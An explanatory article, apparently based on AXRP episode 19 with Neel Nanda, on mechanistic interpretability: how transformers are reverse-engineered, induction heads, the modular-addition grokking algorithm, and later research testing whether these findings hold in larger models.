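# Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability and its theory of impact (AXRP episode 19)

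## What does it mean to reverse-engineer a neural network?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained neural network's weights and internal values to work out which algorithms it runs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network does its task well. The resulting network often works, but training doesn't produce an explanation of how. Neel Nanda is one of the researchers looking for that explanation. Daniel Filan interviewed him about this work, and about why it might reduce the risk from advanced AI, in episode 19 of the AI X-risk Research Podcast, released on 4 February 2023.

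Nanda had studied at Cambridge, done several research internships (one with Filan) and then joined the AI company Anthropic, where he worked with Chris Olah on the internals of language models. By the time of the recording, he had left to do independent research and was about to join the language model interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

Much of the conversation covers three papers that Nanda co-wrote. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out a way of taking apart the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, also from Anthropic, studies one small mechanism from that paper, the induction head, in much larger models. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* deals with a tiny network that learns modular addition, and with grokking,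 in which a network suddenly succeeds on unseen cases long after it has fitted its training data perfectly. Nanda claimed credit for most of the grokking work, which he did after leaving Anthropic. He said that Olah, Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson did far more than he did on the first paper, and that he contributed even less to the second. According to the first paper's contribution statement, Olah discovered induction heads, and Nanda greatly improved the group's thinking about how attention heads combine.

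### Source code from a binary

When Filan asked what mechanistic interpretability is, Nanda called the question "annoyingly fuzzy" and compared the field to reverse-engineering software. Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler turns it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that does the same job but has lost most of the names, comments and visible structure. Reverse engineers can sometimes recover something close to the source from the binary. Nanda wants to do the same with neural networks. The weights correspond to the binary, and the goal is to describe the steps that lead from the input, through intermediate results, to the output.

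The comparison is imperfect because a neural network, unlike a binary, never had source code. Training found weights that work, and it could have turned out that no readable algorithm describes them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a July 2024 talk, Nanda (2024) said the field's core hypothesis is that models learn algorithms people can understand, though nothing in training pushes them to make those algorithms legible. When asked whether he had ever tried to falsify this, he replied that it is really hard to do, because when researchers fail to understand a network, the fault may lie with the researchers. So support for the hypothesis builds one worked example at a time, and a failure is only weak evidence against it.

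Filan asked how much of the work concerns the final weights and how much concerns how training produced them. Nanda answered that, "to a first order", it is entirely about the final network. The question is whether researchers can take a single checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and understand it, even if that takes a great deal of time and effort. He thought that an understanding of training would often follow. But some parts of a network might be left over from early training, like vestigial organs, and only that history would explain them. He knew of no concrete example in 2023 but said he would be very surprised if there were none.

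### The path of a token through a transformer

A transformer language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, typically from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. At each position, the model predicts the next token. Information moves only forwards along the text, so the prediction at the tenth position depends only on the first ten tokens.

The token first passes through the embedding, a lookup table that replaces it with a vector (a list of numbers). This vector has 768 entries in the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, the running example in Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a reference document from December 2022. The vector is the start of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result without overwriting what is already there,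 so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and every layer's output. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and a late layer can read what a much earlier layer wrote.

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Information moves between positions only in the attention layers. Each attention layer has several heads, twelve in small GPT-2, and each head selects earlier positions and copies information from them to the current one. The heads run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. An MLP layer then processes the information at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, of which small GPT-2 has 3,072 per layer. It then applies a function that pushes negative values towards zero, and uses a second matrix to bring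 the result back to the length of the stream.

After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

The two ends of this path are the easiest parts to interpret. An input token and a high logit for "Paris" have clear meanings, whereas an 8.7 somewhere in the middle means nothing by itself. Nanda said he usually starts from something interpretable, ideally at both ends, and works towards the part in between. To keep the middle as small as they could, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They called the lack of MLP layers a major weakness, since these hold two thirds of a standard transformer's weights.

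### Where a head attends and what it copies

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has four weight matrices. The first, $W_Q$, turns the stream at the current position (the destination) into a short vector, the query. The second, $W_K$, turns the stream at each candidate position (a source) into a key of the same length, 64 numbers in small GPT-2. The head then scores every source by the dot product of query and key:

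$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j$$

A softmax over the sources turns these scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to one. That settles where the head attends. For what it copies, $W_V$ turns each source's stream into a value, the head averages the values using the attention weights, and $W_O$ maps the average back to full length and adds it to the stream at the destination:

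$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Interpreting an attention head's queries, keys and values one by one would be a mistake, because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the head only through the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. If you double every entry of $W_K$ and halve every entry of $W_Q$, every query and key changes, but the head does exactly what it did before. Rotating all queries and keys together also leaves its behavior unchanged. The individual numbers in a key are therefore an accident of training, and only the products are meaningful. Elhage and colleagues accordingly describe a head by two circuits, QK for where it attends and OV for what it copies.

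(Queries and keys take up about a sixth of a transformer's layer weights. Nanda said "about a 12th" to Filan, but his explainer has a sixth, and that is what the usual matrix sizes give.)

This separation leads to mistakes. The destination determines only how much a head takes from each source, and what the head takes depends on the source alone. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that had learned what they call skip-trigrams, in which a token somewhere earlier in the text and the current token together raise the probability of a particular next token. For example, a head might learn that after an earlier "keep", "in" should lead to "mind" and "at" should lead to "bay". But the head copies the same thing from "keep" in both cases, so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often saw such bugs, and they count them as an early case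 of interpretability explaining a model's errors.

One-layer models are also a good test of what success would look like. Multiplying the OV circuit out with the embedding and unembedding gives a table from tokens to tokens, with about 2.5 billion entries. Each entry is the amount by which attending to a given input token raises or lowers the logit of a given output token. Elhage and colleagues say that no algorithmic mystery remains. They also concede that this is the kind of understanding someone has of a giant linear regression or a large database, and that nobody could hold all of it in their head.

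### Features and circuits

A description shorter than a table of 2.5 billion entries needs larger units, and the field has two. A feature is a property of the input that the network has computed, such as "this text is Python code" or "this token ends the phrase 'Eiffel Tower'". The working assumption is that a network stores each feature as a direction in its internal space, so a later layer can measure how strongly the feature is present by projecting the vector onto that direction. Nanda argues that this format is natural for a network because its main operations are addition and matrix multiplication. Networks appear to store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. This overlap, which researchers call superposition, means that neurons don't each stand for one feature, which makes MLP layers hard to read.

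A circuit is the set of parts of a network that together carry out one task. In the interview, Nanda gives the example of a model that may receive "Eiffel Tower" as the four tokens "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". The part of the model that turns these into the single feature "this is the Eiffel Tower" is a circuit. He concedes in his explainer that "feature" and "circuit" are both fuzzy terms. They are easiest to understand by following one circuit from the tokens to the logits.

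### The induction head

Suppose a text mentions James Bond, and the word "James" appears again a few sentences later. Judging only from general knowledge of English, "Cameron", "Brown" or a comma could come next, but "Bond" is a decent guess because it followed "James" earlier in this text. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again.

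Suppose "James" is at position 5, "Bond" is at position 6, and the second "James" is at position 40. The model uses two heads. The first, a previous-token head in the first layer, attends from every position to the one before it, whatever the words are. At position 6, it attends to position 5 and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at position 6 now encodes, in separate parts, that the current token is "Bond" and that the previous token was "James".

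The second head is the induction head, in a later layer. At position 40, its query encodes "James". Its keys come from the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 6 encodes that the preceding token was "James". This key matches the query, so nearly all the attention goes to position 6. The head's OV circuit then reads which token is at position 6 and adds a vector to the stream at position 40. The unembedding turns that vector into a higher logit for "Bond".

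A single layer cannot do this. At the start of the model, position 6 holds only the embedding of "Bond" and perhaps some information about its place in the sequence. An attention score compares only two positions, so a first-layer head at position 40 cannot detect that "James" came just before "Bond". It could match "James" with the earlier "James" at position 5, but then it would copy "James". It could also have learned during training that "James" and "Bond" go together, but this is a skip-trigram, which fails for any pair of names that training did not cover.

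Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways for a later head to use an earlier head's output: through its queries, its keys or its values. They call these Q-, K- and V-composition (the names are Nanda's). In the James Bond case the query is plain "James" and the value is plain "Bond". Only the key depends on the earlier head, so this is K-composition. The algebra makes it visible. Let $e$ stand for a token's embedding, and leave out position information and all other heads. After the first layer, the stream at position 6 is $e_{\text{Bond}} + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{\text{James}}$, where "prev" marks the previous-token head. The induction head's score for position 6, computed from position 40, is then

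$$s_{40,6} = e_{\text{James}}^T W_{QK}\, e_{\text{Bond}} \;+\; e_{\text{James}}^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{\text{James}}$$

A one-layer model would have only the first term. The second term is large whenever the matrix $W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ gives a high score to a token paired with itself. This term does not involve "Bond", and such a matrix works for any token.

Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation by feeding their two-layer model a random sequence of tokens, repeated three times, so that statistics about which words tend to go together couldn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. The researchers then checked the weights. A matrix that matches or copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, meaning roughly that groups of tokens raise their own scores. In every induction head, both the matching matrix and the copying matrix were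 strongly positive in this sense. The researchers did not consider the eigenvalue measure a definitive test of copying, but together with the random-sequence result it is good evidence that the mechanism is real.

The two-head account may be incomplete. The 2021 paper reported K-composition with a single first-layer head and no other significant composition in its two-layer model. A software bug had distorted the diagram behind that statement, and the corrected version shows two of the induction heads also drawing on a head that attends to the last several tokens. In the interview, Nanda said the claim that only K-composition occurs was "probably just wrong". He pointed to experiments at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which an induction head did not do especially well when limited to matching one token exactly, but did significantly better with a fuzzier window. His example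 was a headline, "Red cat found in Berkeley", that is repeated before the main text. In the repeat, "Red cat found in" is strong evidence that "Berkeley" comes next, but "in" alone is weak evidence. To use the longer match, the head also needs context at the later position, which involves Q-composition. Nanda had not verified the Redwood results himself. He considered the strict circuit correct and important, but not necessarily the full mechanism.

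A different circuit can produce the same behaviour in models that write each token's position into the residual stream. Nanda points out that one head can find the earlier "James" and copy its position, 5, to position 40. A second head can then add one to that and attend to position 6. This circuit works through the queries instead of the keys. Both circuits predict "Bond" from the same text, so a researcher has to look inside a model to find out which one it uses.

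## How does a small network learn modular addition, and why does it generalise so late?

In modular addition, numbers wrap around, as on a clock where five hours after ten is three. A small transformer trained on this task shows grokking, the late jump to success on unseen cases that Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies the algorithm such a network has learned by the end of training. It then uses that algorithm to study the long period before the jump, when nothing seems to happen.

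Their main network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, as three tokens, and has to output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 113. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They used AdamW, a standard rule for adjusting weights, with weight decay set to 1. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the training loss (the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability). Training accuracy reached 100% early on, but accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes over the training set.

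Until then, the loss on unseen pairs was worse than random guessing. Nanda told Filan this isn't surprising. To match random guessing, the network would have to give all 113 answers equal probability on those pairs, and nothing in training rewards that when the network already gets every training pair right.

### Addition as rotation

On a circle with 113 evenly spaced points, the number $a$ can be represented as a rotation by $a$ points. Rotating by 50 and then by 80 gives a rotation by 130, which ends at the same place as a rotation by 17. Combining rotations is therefore addition modulo 113. The network does this at several frequencies. At frequency $k$, it represents $a$ as the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$.

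First, the embedding turns each input into the sine and cosine of its angle. Nanda pointed out that this is easy, because the lookup table has to store the sine at only 113 values. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs through the standard identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb$$

Finally, the output weights compare the result with every candidate answer $c$:

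$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

This is largest, at 1, when $c$ is the correct answer. The last step is easy as well, since $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are fixed numbers that the weights can store. The hard part is multiplying a term in $a$ by a term in $b$, and two of the attention heads do some of this. From the equals sign, each splits its attention between $a$ and $b$ in proportions that vary as waves in the two inputs. The head multiplies the sines and cosines it copies by these proportions, which gives the required products. The other two heads mostly strengthen the embedding's signal.

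The main network uses five frequencies, $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$, and the logit for $c$ is roughly the sum of the five cosines. Take $50 + 80$, where the correct answer is 17. With $k = 14$ alone, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 against 1, because a shift of 8 points at that speed comes to 112/113 of a full turn. Softmax can turn such a tiny gap into a confident answer only if the weights magnify it enormously. The other frequencies widen the gap:

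| Frequency $k$ | $c = 17$ (correct) | $c = 25$ | $c = 33$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

With all five, the closest wrong answers are 33 and 1, both at about 2.59. (The trained network weights the five waves somewhat unequally, so its actual scores differ a little from these.)

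### Is this really what the network does?

Nanda studied the weights for a week and a half before he saw the algorithm, and took another week or two to refine it. A researcher who looks that long for a pattern could partly be reading it into the weights, so the checks matter.

Some of the evidence comes from comparing the network's parts with the formulas. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple polynomial in sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in each neuron's activity. When Nanda and colleagues replaced these neurons' outputs with the fitted polynomials, the loss rose by only 3%. The five cosines together explain 95% of the variance in the logits.

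The more convincing checks removed parts of the network's computation. When the researchers removed everything except the key frequencies from the logits, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest was doing slight harm. When they instead removed the ten directions that carry the algorithm (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) from the neurons' activity, the loss rose from about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing would give. The network therefore depends on these ten directions and on little else. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks.

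### Three phases behind one jump

Once researchers know the finished algorithm, they can look for signs of it earlier in training. A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly and tracks a network's progress towards an apparently sudden change in behaviour. Nanda and colleagues defined two, both computed from the logits. For a given answer $c$, the logits for all input pairs form a 113 by 113 table, which a Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of waves.

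For the restricted loss, they keep the constant term and the waves that make up $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$ at the five key frequencies, delete the rest, and measure the loss again. This estimates how well the network would do with the general algorithm alone. For the excluded loss, they delete the key frequencies, keep everything else, and measure the loss on the training pairs. This estimates how well it would do from memory. (In the interview, Nanda described the deletions as happening one step earlier, in the neurons' activity.)

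Up to epoch 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss fall together while the restricted loss stays high. The network is memorising, and the key frequencies contribute almost nothing. From 1,400 to 9,400, training and test loss both stay flat. But the excluded loss rises, because the network relies more and more on the key frequencies to get its training pairs right, and the restricted loss starts to fall. The researchers call this circuit formation. Cleanup follows between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the weights shrink sharply and the test loss suddenly drops. The general algorithm has been in place for a while by then, but the remains of memorisation had been overwhelming its output on unseen pairs. Nanda conceded to Filan that the boundary between the two phases isn't perfectly clean, because the restricted loss also falls a good deal during cleanup.

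According to the paper, the network keeps changing after it gets every training pair right because weight decay favours solutions with smaller weights. Memorising takes more weight for every extra pair, whereas the rotation algorithm needs the same amount however many pairs there are. With enough pairs, the algorithm therefore achieves the same training loss with smaller weights.

The experiments with other settings fit this well. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), the networks never grokked. With 60% or more of the pairs in the training set, they generalised immediately, and with 10% or 20% they had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. For addition modulo 53, which has far fewer pairs to memorise, the researchers had to raise the weight decay from 1 to 5 before the network generalised. So grokking needs a moderate amount of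 data, enough for regularisation to favour the general solution but not so much that training finds it straight away.

### Why is the jump so abrupt?

Filan asked why the test loss drops suddenly if one solution grows gradually and the other fades gradually. Nanda said that the paper contained no rigorous answer, and offered several guesses.

The simplest guess is that cleanup speeds itself up. As the general solution improves, the training loss does less to preserve the memorised one. Once weight decay outweighs this, removing some of the memorised solution makes the rest less useful, so the removal accelerates. Another guess is that the effect comes from AdamW, which averages recent gradients but applies weight decay separately, without averaging. Filan mentioned an online comment arguing that the effect should occur with optimisers of this family but not with plain gradient descent. Nanda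 believed a collaborator had also seen it with plain gradient descent, but he had not run that experiment himself.

Nanda's boldest guess is that all circuits form in abrupt transitions, as induction heads do in language models. The parts of a circuit are often useless alone. For example, in a random sequence with one repeated stretch, a head that looks up the previous token doesn't help to predict the next one unless an induction head uses that information. Nanda suggested that random initial weights already contain faint versions of both parts. Strengthening either part makes the other more useful, so progress is very slow at first and then accelerates. He compared this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights.

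Filan was sceptical because the original lottery ticket paper, as he remembered it, showed something much weaker. It found that the weights that ended up largest after training, when reset to their initial values, could be trained alone faster than the full network. This doesn't show that training just locates a subnetwork that was there all along, and Filan expected the other weights to affect how it develops. Nanda admitted that he had not properly read that paper when he first wrote up his grokking work. He added that the original hypothesis concerns individual weights, while his own concerns directions spread over many weights. He had some circumstantial evidence for his version. Before training, the direction that ended up representing one particular sine wave in the embedding already leaned towards that wave more than he would have expected by chance.

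These measures would not let anyone predict a jump, and when Filan asked about this, Nanda accepted the criticism. The measures have no threshold at which something happens, and defining them required the finished circuit, so they became available only after the jump they were supposed to track. Nanda and his co-authors write in the paper that they cannot predict when the transition will occur. Nanda had tried a crude extrapolation from the two main directions in which the logits moved during training. From epoch 8,000 it predicted grokking at about 11,000, and the network grokked at 10,500. But the extrapolation worked only when he computed those directions from the whole run, including the part he was trying to predict.

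### Other networks, other algorithms

The case for studying toy networks is stronger if different networks arrive at the same solution. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the algorithm from modular addition to any finite group. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining two of them into a third, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects, combined by applying one after another. In the extended algorithm, the network stores each element as a matrix, multiplies the two input matrices, and scores each candidate answer by how closely it matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is again a sum of cosines.

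Their networks used this family of circuits for every group they tried. But the particular circuits a network learned, how many it learned, and in what order varied with the random starting weights. Chughtai and colleagues took this as good evidence for a weak form of universality, in which networks share general principles, and against a strong form, in which they also share the details.

Even for modular addition, the algorithm turned out to depend on the architecture. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. With ordinary attention they found the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. With attention fixed so that it treats both inputs alike, they found a different one, the Pizza. The network takes the average of the two points on the circle:

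$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here $E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa)$. The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on $a+b$. To read off the answer, the network has to double that angle, and it can do so without multiplying anything, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and ordinary neurons produce absolute values easily. The resulting logit is about

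$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The first factor is close to zero when $a$ and $b$ lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then near the centre, and the signal almost disappears. This dependence on $a-b$ distinguishes the Pizza algorithm from the Clock, whose logits don't have it. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits of a single isolated circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. One circle alone gave only 32.8% accuracy, but three together gave 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

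When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks may combine the two. But only about a third of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. The paper leaves largely open what the rest do. Nanda and colleagues had found a variant of their algorithm in every network that they trained with weight decay and that generalised, but all of those networks had ordinary attention. I think their account of their own network holds but was a poor guide to what a slightly different network would learn.

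In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to describe all the variants with one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that any number from 0 to 90 can be identified by its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. For example, 10 is the only number in that range with remainders 3 and 10. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors in this way, but a network can do something similar with waves. In the example of $50 + 80$, the answers that score highly at $k = 14$ are 17 and its neighbours in steps of eight: 1, 9, 25 and 33. They call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency gives high scores to a different approximate coset, and the correct answer belongs to all of them. They proved that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of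 the modulus is enough for a comfortable gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. In their experiments, Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention all followed this pattern.

This explains why a handful of frequencies is enough, but it unifies the variants partly by describing them in less detail. It treats Clock and Pizza as two implementations of one template, so a researcher who wants to know how a given network combines its inputs still has to examine that network. The extension to other groups is less secure. McCracken and colleagues report that Dashiell Stander and others, under the same conditions as Chughtai and colleagues, found circuits built on exact cosets in networks trained on reorderings. They regard this as refuting the matrix account's claim to universality and supporting their own account, but they did not test the groups that lie between simple cycles and full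 sets of reorderings.

### A competition decided at the start

The lottery-ticket guess has since received partial support from a proof. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a two-layer network without attention, so the proof does not cover the transformer in the grokking paper. A neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of all frequencies. For each frequency, let $\alpha$ be the size of its wave in the neuron's input weights, $\beta$ its size in the output weights, and $D$ the mismatch between the positions of the two waves. Early in training, with modulus $p$,

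$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

Each wave grows faster the larger it already is and the smaller its mismatch. The mismatch shrinks towards zero, and does so faster when the waves are large. He and colleagues proved that if all frequencies start at equal size, then with high probability the one with the smallest initial mismatch comes to dominate the neuron. In their experiments, a larger starting size also helped a frequency dominate.

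This is close to what Nanda had in mind, since the "tickets" are waves spread over many weights. It also answers part of Filan's objection. When the starting weights are small enough, the frequencies and neurons barely influence one another early on, so the rest of the network does not disturb the competition. But the proof assumes those small weights, neurons that square their input, and a training set containing every pair, which leaves no unseen pairs on which grokking could occur. The proof bounds how long a frequency takes to win within a neuron but does not predict when test accuracy will jump.

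For grokking itself, He and colleagues rely on experiments, using ordinary neurons, addition modulo 23 and 75% of the pairs for training. As in the 2023 account, they find memorisation followed by two further stages, but the details differ. Their test loss falls sharply while the weights are still growing, whereas the transformer's weights had been shrinking since memorisation ended. Single frequencies also stand out in many neurons by the end of memorisation, so the memorised solution is already a noisy version of the final one. The excluded loss, by contrast, rests on the assumption that memorisation is spread thinly over all frequencies. Nanda had told Filan he wasn't sure whether the general algorithm grows alongside the memorised one or takes over its weights, and in this smaller network it seems to take them over.

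## Do findings from small models hold in large ones?

Near the end of the interview, Nanda himself raised the objection that findings from small models, such as a one-layer network that adds modulo 113, may not hold in commercial language models. He told Filan that critics accuse the field of cherry-picking because its best results concern neat, algorithmic tasks, often in tiny models. He thought the criticism was legitimate. Everything known in early 2023 was consistent with the methods working up to some level of difficulty and failing completely beyond it. By his count, researchers had three well-understood circuits in real language models, and he wanted at least twenty.

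His main evidence on the other side was the induction head, which predicts "Bond" after the second "James".

### One circuit in 34 models

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) examined 34 transformers at many points during training to find out whether induction heads are behind in-context learning, the use of text far back in the prompt to predict what comes next. They scored in-context learning as a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text minus its average loss on the 500th. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a score of 0.4 means that the correct token gets, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

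In models with at least two layers, the score stays below 0.15 at first, then jumps to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and remains there. Induction heads form in the same window, and the change is large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall training loss. The researchers counted a head as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attended to the token that followed the current one last time and raised that token's logit. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models get better at completing "Dursleys" after the jump. They get worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier cases of "Mrs".

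One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, don't make the jump. But they differ from deeper models in many other ways, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to test the connection. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The head learns the number $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The key at "Bond" now contains some of "James", so a single layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. In the interview, Nanda correctly said that smeared keys make one-layer models much better at in-context learning, but he remembered smeared-key models having no bump and no sudden transition, which differs from what the paper reports.

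The researchers also ablated (removed) heads in trained models. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning, as the paper scored it, came from induction heads. This is the paper's strongest evidence, but Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the larger models, which range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They also had at most 15 snapshots of each large model, compared with 200 for the small ones, so the coincidence in timing is weaker evidence for the large models. Perhaps models learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads are only one of the results. The paper's last argument is that large models look like small ones on every measurement, so the mechanism is probably the same. Nanda thought the conclusion was correct but said that counting this as a separate argument was "kind of cheating".

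Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model suggest that the mechanism generalises. One meets the definition on random tokens and also translates, by attending from a word in one language to the word that should come next in another. Another handles invented lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the digit depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head places about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. These are a few hand-picked examples, so they show that such heads exist but not how much of in-context learning depends on them.

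After the jump, the score is about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score leaves out. This weakens the argument from similarity, because a measure that barely separates a tiny model from a large one provides little evidence about whether they work in the same way. When Filan asked in 2023 whether anyone had explained the constant score, Nanda said it still confused him.

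### What do these heads contribute?

Even in a small model, the standard account of an induction head leaves out a good deal. Nanda mentioned Redwood Research's work on this but gave no figures. They appear in Redwood's post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. Redwood studied a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers, using text that ended in a token for which repetition tends to help prediction. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the researchers fed the model's two induction heads unrelated text. An explanation of these heads has to account for that difference of 0.053.

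They then gave the heads only the information that the strict account allows: the current token for the query, the previous token for the key, and the attended token for the value. This recovered 35% of the difference. Restricting only the query recovered 51%, compared with 79% for only the key and 90% for only the value. Allowing queries and keys to use the last three tokens, along with the average behaviour of the first-layer heads, raised the total from 35% to 76%. The best versions, which also accounted for heads that attend to other copies of the same token, reached 86% and 91%. So the strict account is a simplification even where researchers know the mechanism best. Since Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by what they do, finding one in a large model doesn't establish that it works as the strict account describes.

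A more serious challenge concerns what in-context learning means. Most people use the term for few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task. Suppose the prompt is "hot → cold, tall → short, big →". The current token is the arrow, so strict copying would suggest "cold" or "short", which followed the earlier arrows. The right answer, "small", isn't in the prompt. A model could produce it with function vector heads, which extract a compact representation of the task (here, "give the opposite") from the examples. Researchers find these heads by averaging a head's output over prompts with correct examples and inserting the average into prompts with shuffled answers. A head scores highly if this restores the correct answer.

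In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few heads rank in the top 2% on both induction and function vector scores, but function vector heads still tend to have high induction scores. To separate the effects, the researchers removed each kind of head while sparing the top heads of the other kind. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads hurt it badly, and the gap grew with model size. On Olsson's score, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though less clearly as models grew.

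This is a direct case of a conclusion from small models failing in larger ones. In the smallest model, induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally for few-shot learning. Induction heads may still matter in other ways, though. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000, and many function vector heads had started as induction heads. The researchers suspect that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one, but they didn't test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

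The answer also depends on the task and on how the model was built. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with two others, one grown by duplicating layers during training and one that runs the same layers twice. Removing induction heads harmed both few-shot performance and the prediction of late tokens more in these two models than in the ordinary one.

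Attention heads may not be the most important part of the circuit. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) covers eight small open models and a simple copying task. Removing the strongest induction head hurt copying, but removing the MLP layer next to it did comparable or greater damage. In the smallest model, the in-context learning score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP layer.

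### Do language models add by rotation?

Nanda wondered in 2023 whether language models add numbers using a relative of the modular addition network's rotation algorithm. Ordinary addition isn't modular, but finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, and a model that reads digits in pairs works roughly modulo 100. He had some suggestive evidence from a toy model, and said that finding such an algorithm in language models would strongly support the study of toy models.

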